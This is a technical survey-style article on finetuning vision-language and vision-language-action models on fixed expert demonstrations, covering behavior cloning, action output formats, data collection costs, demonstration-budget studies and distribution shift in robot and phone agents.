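# Finetuning Vision-Language Models on Fixed Demonstration Datasets

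## What does it mean to finetune a vision-language model on fixed demonstrations?

Finetuning on fixed demonstrations is a common way to turn a neural network that can describe pictures into one that can act. The network is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers collect demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert completing tasks, and train the VLM further to match what the expert did at each recorded step. The demonstrations are "fixed" because they are all recorded before training begins and none are added during it. The finished model may operate a computer, do chores in a simulated house or control a robot arm.

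The method is simple and reuses what the VLM has already learned from the web. But Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), who introduced a household agent called EMMA in *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld*, argued that the method is suboptimal for three reasons. To weigh those reasons, we need to know exactly what the training optimizes.

### From describing to acting

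*OpenVLA* (2024) describes the three main parts of most recent VLMs. A vision encoder divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the language model's input format. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the prompt and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training on images and text from the web adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

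The vocabulary for describing an agent that makes a series of decisions comes from reinforcement learning. The state is the complete situation at one moment, including where every object is, whether the drawer is open, and how the arm is bent. The observation is the part of the state the agent receives, typically one or more camera images and, on a robot, the angles of its joints. An action is what the agent outputs in response. The policy is the rule that picks an action from the observation and the instruction; here, it is the finetuned network. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps in one attempt. A reward is a number that scores what happens. For household and robot tasks it is often sparse, meaning 1 if the goal holds and 0 otherwise.

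Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, put these pieces together for a benchmark of 130 simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm. The formal aim is a policy π that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} g(s_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step t and $g(s_t)$ equals 1 when the goal holds. The small π under the expectation sign matters a good deal: the average runs over states that the policy itself brings about.

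Behavior cloning (BC), which is what supervised finetuning amounts to when the examples are demonstrations, maximizes something else:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\ell)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)\right]$$

Here D is the fixed dataset, τ one demonstration in it, ℓ its instruction, $o_t$ and $a_t$ the recorded observation and expert action at step t, and θ the network's adjustable weights. Training changes the weights to increase the sum, over all recorded steps, of the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. An expert action with probability 0.99 contributes about −0.01 to the sum and one with probability 0.5 about −0.69, so the weights change mostly in response to steps where the policy gives the expert's action a low probability. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes an objective of this form as the usual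 one for robot models built on VLMs.

The cloning loss contains no reward and averages over situations the expert encountered. It therefore weights every recorded step equally. It penalizes a policy as much for wavering between two equally good routes to the table as for wavering over closing the gripper, though only the gripper action may affect whether the bowl arrives. Liu and colleagues call the loss a surrogate because it leaves out reward, and they use it because reinforcement learning from sparse rewards is hard.

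### Getting actions out of a language model

A VLM outputs text, so using one to act requires a way to turn text into movement. The simplest is to express actions as sentences, which leaves the model's output unchanged. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test bed of household chores that exists both as a text game and as a simulated house with camera images. In either version, the agent can issue high-level text commands. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten for its ALFWorld agent: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. In the ALFWorld paper, separate software turns each of the agent's commands into motion in the simulated house. For "go to", it computes the shortest path and moves the agent along it. Because the policy never outputs joint angles, much of the difficulty of acting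 is handled outside the model, which is a reason for caution when comparing the success rates of text agents with those of robots.

Because a robot arm needs numeric commands, *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) divides each dimension of the arm's movement into 256 equal bins and assigns a token to each bin, so that the VLM can write out a movement as it would write a word. The result is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters and openly available weights, works the same way. It replaces the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with action tokens and keeps the ordinary next-token loss, computed only on the action tokens, which is the unchanged behavior cloning objective.

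Binning rounds off fine detail, and generating tokens one at a time is slow. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports that OpenVLA takes 0.33 seconds on a data-center GPU to produce the action for one step, while two-armed robots may need 25 to 50 commands a second. Many systems therefore predict an action chunk, several consecutive actions that the robot executes without a new observation. Generating an eight-step chunk one token at a time, with seven numbers per step, takes 56 passes through the language model.

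The third approach gives the job to a separate action network. For the robot model π0, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, attached a network of 300 million parameters to a VLM of 3 billion. It outputs 50 consecutive actions at once, as ordinary decimals, and it trains by flow matching, a technique that *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes as learning a velocity field. The steps are these. Take the expert's chunk A and a block of random noise ε of the same shape. Pick a number τ between 0 and 1 and blend the two:

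$$A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

Then feed the network the blend, together with the VLM's encoding of the observation and the instruction, and train it to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\,\left\|\,v_\theta(A^{\tau},\tau,o,\ell)-(A-\varepsilon)\,\right\|^2$$

So in place of a log-probability, flow matching minimizes the squared error between the direction $v_\theta$ that the network predicts and the true direction from the noise to the expert's actions. In use, the robot's computer starts from fresh noise and takes small steps along the predicted direction, ten of them in π0, until the noise has become a usable chunk. (The π0 paper prints the target as ε − A, which does not fit its own stepping rule; *Generative Predictive Control* (2025) has the consistent sign.)

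Starting from noise helps because different noise can lead to different actions. If some experts went left around a cup and others went right, the network can reproduce either path, whereas a plain average would go through the cup. It is less clear how much this helps in practice. Kim and colleagues had the network output the action values directly, trained it on the absolute error, and found that it performed as well as a version that used diffusion, a close relative of flow matching. With that recipe, which also predicted whole chunks of actions in one pass, OpenVLA's average success rate on four sets of LIBERO tasks rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. A poor score after finetuning can therefore come from how a model outputs actions rather than from the use of fixed demonstrations.

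Some models combine these approaches. π0.5, the successor to π0, uses discrete tokens in its first training stage and a flow-matching network in the second, and it writes out a subtask such as "pick up the plate" before it moves. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes the current norm as a VLM of 2 to 4 billion parameters with a diffusion network, a flow-matching network, or a discrete tokenizer on top. Whatever the output format, the training target is only the expert's recorded action.

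### What one training record contains

Yang and colleagues work through the text version of a household task, putting a spray bottle on the toilet. The agent's first command is "go to cabinet 1", where it finds a cloth and some soap but no spray bottle. It then goes to cabinet 2, opens it, takes the bottle, walks to the toilet and puts the bottle down, for a total of six commands. As a demonstration for a VLM, this sequence would become six training records. The first would contain the instruction, the camera image at the starting position, and the target text "go to cabinet 1". The second would contain the same instruction, the image in front of cabinet 1, and the target text "go to cabinet 2". No record includes the earlier steps, so the policy has to choose each command from the current image and the instruction alone.

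EMMA's dataset has 15,247 demonstrations, which yield 178,585 such image-and-text pairs, or about 12 per demonstration. The expert was a rule-based planner with complete information about the house, including things no camera image would show. A planner that already has the bottle's location doesn't need to search the cabinets for it, so the demonstrations may well contain little of the searching that an agent with only a camera must do.

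A robot record has the same parts. For the LIBERO instruction to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put the bowl in it, one record holds that sentence, a camera image, perhaps the arm's joint angles, and seven numbers for the action: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper. If each number runs from −1 to 1, the expert might move the hand forward at 0.5 and down at −0.25, with no sideways movement or rotation and the gripper at the top of its range. With bins numbered from 0 to 255, the target becomes "192 128 96 128 128 128 255". The input to RT-2 is a question, "what action should the robot take to" followed by the task. Its output format has eight values because it adds a signal for ending the attempt, but the sample answer that Brohan and colleagues print, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has only seven.

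For π0, the target would be the next 50 actions as decimals, which is one second of motion at the robot's top rate of 50 commands a second. At that rate, a thirty-second recording gives 1,500 records, nearly all close copies of their neighbors. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of how much experience a robot dataset holds, and the number of demonstrations or distinct scenes is usually more informative.

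### Broad pretraining, then the target task

In robotics, "finetuning" can refer to either of two rounds of training, since both start from an existing model. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by purpose. Pretraining gives a VLM a basic ability to act, and post-training adapts the resulting general-purpose model to a particular task, environment or budget.

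OpenVLA was pretrained on 970,000 robot demonstrations from *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a pooled collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Training took two weeks on 64 GPUs and made 27 passes through the data, compared with the one or two that are normal for language models. π0 was pretrained on about 10,000 hours of recordings covering 68 tasks on seven robot setups, plus Open X-Embodiment data. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots that also pairs a VLM with a flow-matching network, was trained on a mix of robot recordings, human videos and synthetic data. For π0.5, which its developers tested in homes absent from the training data, 97.6% of the examples in the first training stage came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework.

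The second round is much smaller. The π0 team used about 5 hours of demonstrations for the simplest target tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. Kim and colleagues adapted OpenVLA with 500 demonstrations for each set of ten LIBERO tasks, training once on a fixed dataset with no new data from the robot. This is the purest form of finetuning on fixed demonstrations. The π0 team's intuition for using two rounds is that carefully selected demonstrations show fluent work with few mistakes, while the broader, messier pretraining data includes corrections and recoveries. This is plausible, and it implies that some of a finetuned robot model's resilience may come from its pretraining data.

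EMMA had no such first round. Its VLM could already write English but had no training in acting when Yang and colleagues finetuned it on the household demonstrations, updating only the projector. Before interacting with the simulated house, the model could learn how the house responds to commands only from this fixed dataset. π0 uses the target demonstrations only in the last stage of training, so a result about fixed demonstrations in one setting may not hold in the other.

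### The three-part claim

In section 2.1 of the EMMA paper, Yang and colleagues write that finetuning a pretrained VLM on demonstrations collected in advance is suboptimal because of "the diversity of environments and tasks", "the lack of large-scale expert annotations" and the challenges of distribution shift. They cite RT-2 for the first reason, Open X-Embodiment for the second, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) for the third.

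The citations give uneven support. Brohan and colleagues do write that robot data is unlikely to match the scale of web data in the near future, and that RT-2's physical skills stay within the range of its robot data. But their main result is that web pretraining greatly improved how the robot handled unfamiliar objects and instructions, so RT-2 is as much a partial solution to the lack of diversity as evidence of it. Yang and colleagues cite Open X-Embodiment for the data shortage, but it is also an attempt to relieve that shortage. Levine and colleagues wrote a tutorial on offline reinforcement learning, which tries to maximize reward using previously collected data, without further interaction. Behavior cloning also uses only previously collected data but does not try to maximize reward, so the two methods need not have the same problems.

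Yang and colleagues also don't test the three reasons separately. In their main comparison, a VLM trained to imitate the demonstrations completes 22% of unseen tasks, while EMMA, which then learns from corrections to its own attempts, completes 82%. We can't tell from this how much of the gap each cause explains. Diversity and scarcity are hard to separate even in principle, because the variety of homes, objects and instructions largely determines how many demonstrations are needed. If expert recordings were free, one could record every kind of kitchen, and both problems would shrink. Distribution shift is a different kind of issue and consists of two problems.

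### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and what it meets in use. Environment shift happens when the scene, task, instruction or machine differs from those in the recordings. Policy-induced shift happens when the agent's own actions lead it to states that the expert never visited. Writing E for an environment (a particular kitchen with a particular task), π* for the expert and $d_E^{\pi}$ for the mix of states that a policy π passes through in E, the difference is

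$$\text{training: } E\sim p_{\text{train}},\; s\sim d_E^{\pi^*}\qquad\quad \text{use: } E\sim p_{\text{test}},\; s\sim d_E^{\pi_\theta}$$

Environment shift is a change from $p_{\text{train}}$ to $p_{\text{test}}$. Policy-induced shift is a change from $d_E^{\pi^*}$ to $d_E^{\pi_\theta}$, and it can occur even in a kitchen where the expert recorded dozens of demonstrations. For example, an agent that picks up a pan when the task calls for a mug is then in a situation that no demonstration of the task includes. Each such error makes the next more likely, so small errors can compound over an attempt.

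In principle an experimenter can measure each kind of shift separately. To measure environment shift alone, the experimenter can have an expert do the task in a new kitchen, show the model each image along the way, and compare its proposed action with the expert's without carrying it out. To measure policy-induced shift alone, the experimenter can let the model act in a training kitchen with every object where it was in the recordings. Ordinary test scores usually combine the two. ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets: 140 "seen" tasks in familiar rooms with the objects rearranged, and 134 "unseen" tasks in rooms absent from training. An agent's score on the unseen set reflects both the unfamiliar rooms and any problems caused by the agent's own actions there. In Kim and colleagues' LIBERO experiments, the model is trained and tested on the same ten tasks, so the environment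 changes little and a high score is weak evidence of how the model would perform in new scenes.

Authors use "distribution shift" for both environment shift and policy-induced shift. In LIBERO, Liu and colleagues use it for changes in objects, layouts and goals from one task to another, which is environment shift. Yang and colleagues mainly mean policy-induced shift. They explain that the states an agent visits depend on its own policy, which is why errors accumulate in plain behavior cloning. They list environment shift as "diversity."

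The two kinds of shift call for different remedies. Recordings from more kitchens directly address environment shift, but they help less when the agent is holding the wrong pan if the expert picked up the mug in every kitchen. The two kinds can also compound. An unfamiliar room makes a first mistake more likely, and the mistake then leads to states that are unfamiliar both because the room is new and because the expert never made that mistake.

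## Why are expert demonstrations scarce, and how many does a new task need?

For expert annotation, someone has to perform the task on the robot or phone while software records each action. Someone also has to supply the labels, usually a written instruction, the boundaries between subtasks, and whether the attempt succeeded. In EMMA's simulated house, a rule-based planner let both be done with almost no human effort, but real robots and apps have no such planner.

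### What the recordings cost

Robotics began without a stock of existing recordings. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist, and finds nothing comparable for robots. Researchers usually collect data by teleoperation instead, in which a person uses controls to steer a robot through the task. This occupies both the person and the robot for every minute of data. Operators often can't feel what the gripper is touching, which makes delicate work hard to record well. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the collected data proves useful.

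Recording the 76,000 successful demonstrations in *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) took 50 people, 18 copies of one robot setup and 12 months. This produced 350 hours of data, or seven hours per person, so setup was presumably most of the work. Collectors wheeled the robot to a new scene, placed and calibrated the cameras, and typed in every task the scene allowed. Software then picked tasks from the list at random, so that people would not record only the easy ones. After about 20 minutes of recording, they moved the robot again. They marked roughly 16,000 further attempts as failures. Crowd workers wrote the instructions afterward, up to three per demonstration.

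That effort produced more variety than volume. Khazatsky and colleagues count 1.4 million recordings but only 311 scenes in *Open X-Embodiment*, which pools data from 21 institutions. DROID has about one eighteenth as many recordings but 564 scenes. An earlier Google dataset of 130,000 demonstrations covers only two scenes.

Missing labels can make good recordings unusable. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports keeping about 38,000 DROID demonstrations, or 230 hours, after discarding those with no motion or without valid instructions or action annotations. *MolmoAct2* (2026) started from the same recordings but used language annotations released later and a filter that cuts idle stretches. It kept 74,604 demonstrations. The two filters differ in other ways, so labels may not explain the whole gap. Still, recovering those demonstrations required no new robot data collection. The hardware is also getting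 cheaper. *MolmoAct2*'s own two-armed collection setup costs less than $6,000.

AndroidControl is the standard example of how much work it takes to collect phone demonstrations. Li, Bishop and colleagues spent a year collecting its 15,283 demonstrations across 833 Android apps (*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, 2024). Twenty paid annotators, each with several weeks of training, operated real phones through a web page. For each demonstration, they wrote down the goal, typed a short description before each action, and finally tagged the attempt as successful, failed or infeasible. Demonstrations averaged 5.5 steps, so the annotators typed about 84,000 descriptions, and labeling was much of the work.

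Li and colleagues had 20 people produce 15,283 demonstrations over a year, which *UIShift* (Gao, Zhang and Xu, 2025) describes as "one year of paid annotation effort". That year is calendar time. The output comes to about three demonstrations per person per working day, and Li and colleagues give no hours, so the total labor could be well below 20 person-years. Plain phone recordings were not especially scarce even then, since the older Android in the Wild dataset has 715,142 demonstrations. But by Li and colleagues' count, the 505,000 of them that take place in apps share only about 1,600 distinct instructions.

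### The jump in supply by 2026

Handheld grippers and machine labeling have made robot data much more plentiful. With a handheld gripper, usually a design called the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a person does the task with their own arm. The gripper is fitted with a camera, so no robot needs to be present.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) combines them, pretraining a VLA on more than 100,000 hours of UMI recordings, nearly 300 times the length of DROID. Software cut the recordings into clips of equal length, so nobody had to mark where subtasks begin and end. A VLM with 27 billion parameters then described how the grippers and objects changed during each clip. Labeling the whole dataset took about two weeks.

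These labels describe what happens in a clip, such as "the gripper closes on the cup and the cup moves from the counter into the sink", whereas a person would give an instruction like "clear the counter". The model therefore learns to produce the motion that leads from the current scene to a described one. A second training stage, on about 10,000 hours, taught it to follow ordinary requests and control real robots. More than 7,200 of those hours came from Xiaomi's own robots and over 1,000 from UMI recordings that people had divided and labeled by hand. The rest came from public datasets, including DROID. People also chose the clip boundaries for the robot recordings, and a VLM wrote the instructions.

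Xiaomi's researchers measured how much the hours recorded without a robot contribute. They pretrained copies of a 5-billion-parameter version of the model on different fractions of a 20,000-hour subset, gave every copy the same robot training, and tested them on four household tasks, in homes and with objects that were not in the data. The success rate was 26% without action pretraining, 53% with an eighth of the subset (about 2,500 hours), and 75% with all 20,000 hours. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added 6 points. Each added hour helped less as the data grew, but this is good evidence that recordings made without a robot can improve a robot's behavior.

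Other laboratories report similar amounts. *Gravis* (2026) lists about 370,000 hours of pretraining data, most of it first-person video of people using their hands. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 50,000 hours of such video and then finetuned on 50 robot demonstrations per task. The hours below are approximate.

| Source | First-person human video | Handheld grippers | Robots |
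|---|---|---|---|
| Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024 | none | none | 350 hours |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026 | none | 100,000 hours | 7,200 hours, plus public datasets |
| *Gravis*, 2026 | 267,000 hours | 82,000 hours | 22,000 hours |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, 2026 | 50,000 hours | none | 50 demonstrations per task |

The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes the field as moving toward learning mostly from human video, with robot data as "a thin alignment layer". Robot data is becoming a small share of the total, but the amount has grown. The 22,000 robot hours in *Gravis* are more than 60 times what DROID's 50 collectors recorded in a year.

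### What a robot demonstration has that the cheaper data lacks

A teleoperated recording pairs each camera image with a command that the robot carried out, so the robot can make the recorded motion. A handheld gripper records the path of a person's hand. Khazatsky and colleagues point out that handheld recordings usually include only the view from the wrist, and that a robot arm may not be able to reproduce a human arm's motion. These recordings also contain no wheel or waist motion for a mobile robot.

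Xiaomi solves this by writing each arm action as a change from the gripper's current position and orientation. A forward movement then has the same numbers whatever is holding the gripper. The loss ignores any action dimension missing from a recording, such as wheel speed, so the model still has to learn those dimensions from robot data.

Human video is further removed, because it shows hand movements but records no commands. For *Gravis*, the researchers derived gripper movements from the people's hands. *Ego Guidance* treats Ego4D, a collection of 3,976 hours of first-person video, as having no actions, because its action labels are unusable for this purpose. Such video can still teach a model what tends to happen next in a scene. *Ego4WAM* (2026) describes a way to build on that idea in three stages, training the model first on video alone, then on data with recorded actions, and finally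 on demonstrations from the robot it will control.

It isn't settled how much robot data the last stage of training needs. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports that carefully recorded handheld demonstrations can replace teleoperation as the data for a specific task, which would remove the need for a robot during data collection. *Open-HumanWAM* found that pretraining on human video raised success on real robots, most of all when the scene looked different from the demonstrations. But *Open-HumanWAM* still finetuned on demonstrations from the robot itself, which is the more common practice.

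### Learning from recordings without instructions

On phones and computers the device itself records the actions, so labels account for more of the cost. Software can now write many of these labels. In *MobileA3gent* (2025), automatic labeling of phone recordings cost up to 99.9% less than human annotation, and models trained on the result lost less than 2% in accuracy at choosing actions from an overall goal. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes a broader shift from manual annotation to generated tasks and recordings that a program can check, but calls the reliability of those checks an open problem.

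Gao and colleagues' method uses no instructions. It takes two screenshots from an existing recording, one from before a user's action and one from after, and the VLM predicts the action. For example, if the first shows a list of alarms and the second an empty form for a new alarm, the answer is a tap on the "add" button, at coordinates the recording already contains. In a harder version, the second screenshot is taken up to four steps after the first, and the VLM predicts the first of those steps. Robotics researchers call the general idea inverse dynamics.

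The researchers trained with reinforcement learning instead of behavior cloning. The model proposes several answers for each pair. A simple program gives one point for the correct format and another for the correct action, counting a tap as correct if it falls anywhere inside the right button. The update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. None of the proposed actions is executed on a phone, so the data stay fixed.

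AndroidControl tests whether a model can predict the next action from a recorded screen. Before finetuning, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters got 65.4% of actions right when given an instruction for the individual step and 37.2% when given only the overall goal. Training on 2,000 screenshot pairs raised these scores to 86.0% and 55.2%. With 1,000 examples each, screenshot pairs worked about as well as pairs of screens and goals, and the best versions of both reached 56.1% when the test gave only the goal. Ordinary supervised finetuning on 1,000 screenshot pairs lowered the original scores to 38.9% and 20.4%. Gao and colleagues think that forcing a single correct answer for every pair damages the model's ability to follow instructions, which the training task never uses.

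These results show that a small amount of unlabeled data can help a lot, but they do not yet show that it can replace labels. UI-TARS, which was trained on far more data with instructions, scores 72.5% when given only the goal. Gao and colleagues took their pairs from AndroidControl, whose annotators had already performed every action, so their experiment reduced the need for labels but not for expert actions. They propose using software that explores apps by itself, which would reduce the need for both, but they did not test it.

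### Forecasts for a general phone agent

Li and colleagues finetuned a small Google language model on up to 13,604 demonstrations to estimate how many an agent would need to handle phone tasks in general. The model read a text description of the screen. Each tenfold increase in demonstrations raised the share of correct steps by about the same number of percentage points.

If every step succeeds with probability p and the agent cannot recover from an error, it completes a five-step task with probability p⁵, so finishing 95% of such tasks requires p to be about 0.99. Extrapolating the trend in step accuracy suggests that reaching this level would take about 2 million demonstrations for the kinds of tasks and apps in the training data, and 150 million for unfamiliar ones. At AndroidControl's pace, collecting 2 million demonstrations would take about 130 years of work.

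The forecast is rough, but it gives reason to doubt that human recording alone can produce a general agent. It extends the line more than a hundredfold beyond the data and rests on one text-only model from 2023. It is also pessimistic because it assumes the agent can't recover from any mistake, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Most people who finetune a model want a much narrower agent that does a handful of tasks on one machine.

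### Six robot models on a demonstration budget

*How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) measured how many demonstrations pretrained models need to learn a task in simulation. The study used behavior cloning to finetune six models: π0, π0.5, and GR00T N1, N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7. The tasks came from four ten-task suites of the LIBERO benchmark. Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which objects appear, Goal varies what to do with them, and Long chains several subtasks together. The study included 120 finetuning runs and more than 550,000 simulated attempts.

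Each demonstration budget in this study covers a whole suite of ten tasks. A budget of 50 therefore provides about five demonstrations per task if they are evenly spread, and a budget of 5 leaves at least half the tasks with none. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for the five models the researchers tested at limited budgets. Each figure is the best result from any point in the training run, measured over 400 attempts.

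| Suite and budget | π0 | π0.5 | N1.5 | N1.6 | N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, 25 | 35.8 | 75.0 | 44.8 | 4.5 | 27.5 |
| Spatial, 50 | 63.0 | 94.2 | 73.0 | 30.8 | 60.5 |
| Spatial, all 432 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Object, 25 | 12.0 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Object, 50 | 44.5 | 86.2 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 59.2 |
| Object, all 454 | 96.8 | 98.5 | not run | not run | not run |
| Goal, 25 | 21.5 | 50.0 | 35.8 | 7.5 | 19.8 |
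| Goal, 50 | 42.8 | 73.8 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Goal, all 428 | 92.8 | 98.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| Long, 50 | 14.5 | 66.5 | 24.5 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| Long, 100 | 49.8 | 86.8 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Long, all 379 | 85.0 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.8 |

With all 432 Spatial demonstrations, these five models score 97 to 99%. (The sixth, the original GR00T N1, reaches 84.2%.) With 50 demonstrations, the five range from 31 to 94%. A benchmark score after finetuning on the full dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many demonstrations a model needs.

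π0.5 is ahead at every limited budget on every suite. To match π0 it needed between a half and a fifth as many demonstrations, and on Long it did better with 25 (63.5%) than π0 did with 100. The two models share an architecture and differ mainly in pretraining, which makes pretraining the likely reason. Newer is not always better, though. N1.6 and N1.7 reportedly perform better than N1.5 before any finetuning, yet N1.5 beats both at every limited budget on Spatial, Object and Goal. Which parts of the network the training updates matters too: holding the VLM fixed hurt the π models badly and the recent GR00T models very little.

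The study leaves the size of these gaps somewhat uncertain. Each limited-budget run made six to eight passes through its data, so a run with 25 demonstrations also had about half as many weight updates as a run with 50. Some of the low scores may reflect too little training rather than too few demonstrations. Picking the best point in each run by its test score also slightly inflates every model's result. The results come from simulation, where a bowl doesn't slip the way a real one does.

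### Twelve to 200 demonstrations on a real arm

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, ran a similar comparison on an SO-101, a robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The task was to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. One operator recorded the demonstrations, and Cowling trained four policies on nested sets of 12 to 200 of them. The resulting models made 1,340 scored attempts, each limited to 30 seconds.

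ACT and Diffusion Policy started without any robot pretraining. ACT is a small network that predicts long action chunks, and Diffusion Policy produces actions by gradually removing noise. The other two, π0.5 and the much smaller SmolVLA, are pretrained VLAs. Two policies appear twice in the table because Cowling trained them in two ways. The figures are successes out of attempts in the main comparison.

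| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5, whole action network trained | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| π0.5, small adapters trained | 1/30 | 2/30 | 1/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 0/20 | 1/20 | 0/20 | 0/30 | 2/20 |

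Pretraining helped a lot when data was scarce. With 25 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time and ACT 28%. With 100 or more, ACT did at least as well, succeeding about 90% of the time against 73 to 75% for π0.5, although with 40 attempts per figure that lead could be due to chance. Recordings of the failures show that by 25 demonstrations π0.5 had almost stopped missing the ball. Most of its remaining failures came from losing its grip or knocking the ball away.

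Which weights were trained and whether idle time was cut from the recordings mattered as much as the number of demonstrations. With low-rank adaptation, a memory-saving method that trained only 0.07% of the model's weights, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. Training its whole action network on the same data for the same number of steps gave 130 successes in 200 attempts. The operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving in each recording, and Diffusion Policy apparently learned to wait too, since the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle start from the same demonstrations, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150. SmolVLA, trained on the uncut recordings, never started in 94 of 200 attempts, which explains most of its dip after 50 demonstrations.

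Cowling's design has the opposite problem to Chand and Villa Floran's. Every run of a given policy had the same number of training steps, so π0.5 saw each frame about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but only about twice with 200. Its flat curve could therefore reflect a real ceiling or too little training, and Cowling says it is impossible to determine which from this study. The results are also noisy. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice on ten placements of the balls, the two scores differed by 2 out of 10 on average.

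Demonstrations of a simple task like this one take little time to record. Each lasted 17 seconds on average, so all 200 amount to less than an hour, not counting the time to reset the balls. Harder tasks take far longer. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the model's project page, gives results after finetuning on four tasks absent from the team's own robot data: packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer and packing a box. With an average of 9 hours of demonstrations per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time and π0.5 40%. With 36 hours per task, the rates were 85% and 53%. On the printer task, Xiaomi's model fell from 70% to 60% with the additional data, though with ten attempts per task that is a difference of one attempt.

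## Why does a model finetuned in some settings fail in others?

Most of the success rates so far come from tests in nearly the same setting as the recordings, where rates can be very high. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. A factory can keep the parts, lighting and cameras nearly constant, but homes differ from one another, and a phone app can look different after an update.

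The settings where a model is used can differ from its demonstrations in the scene's appearance, the camera position, the object layout, the wording of the instruction, the task and the machine. For an agent that works on a screen, the app or website can also change. Some of these changes affect only what the model sees, while others also affect what it should do. For example, a robot's hand should still take the same path to a bowl if the camera moves a little, but it needs a different path if the bowl moves.

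### What a 98% score covers

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists scores between 97.1% and 98.6% for four recent models on LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm benchmark. These scores come from tests with very little variation. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the starting scenes differ in LIBERO's Object suite, where the robot must pick up a named item. In six of the ten tasks, the item starts in the same place in all 50 test scenes, and in the other four its starting position varies by at most 1.9 cm. Each of these positions is within 4.8 mm of a starting position in the training demonstrations.

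The researchers then moved the item by 4 to 12 cm and left the rest of the scene alone. Moving an object can make a task impossible, so they kept only placements where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA scored 97.8% on the standard scenes and 22.1% on the moved ones, while π0.5 scored 98.2% and 89.5%. The three other models scored between 12.9% and 61.0% on the moved scenes.

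Part of the weakness comes from how the robot runs the model. The public configuration of π0.5 executes 50 predicted actions, or 2.5 seconds on LIBERO, before it uses a new camera image. With that setting π0.5 scored 40.2% on the moved placements, and with a new image every ten actions it scored 89.5%. X-VLA scored about 22% with a new image every 30 actions and also with one every ten, so more frequent images don't help every model.

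Further training on the same scenes can make a model worse at handling moved placements. Ide and colleagues took a π0.5 model already finetuned on LIBERO and trained it further on single tasks, using scripted demonstrations that never began at a moved placement. On one task, its standard score stayed at 100% while its score on moved placements fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. The score on moved placements fell in all 21 combinations of task and training recipe. With LIBERO's own human demonstrations, the average loss was only 6.6 points, so the damage depends a lot on which demonstrations the model copies. The standard score barely dropped with either kind of demonstration.

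### Changing one thing at a time

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the LIBERO benchmark by changing the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0 both succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard benchmark, but their success rates fell to about zero when the objects' positions changed. π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one suite. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing.

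Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized motions. The result with the missing bottle fits that conclusion, but a score of zero after a move can also mean that the new position was too hard for any model. Ide and colleagues' check rules this out for their smaller moves, where the models ranged from nearly unaffected to failing almost completely.

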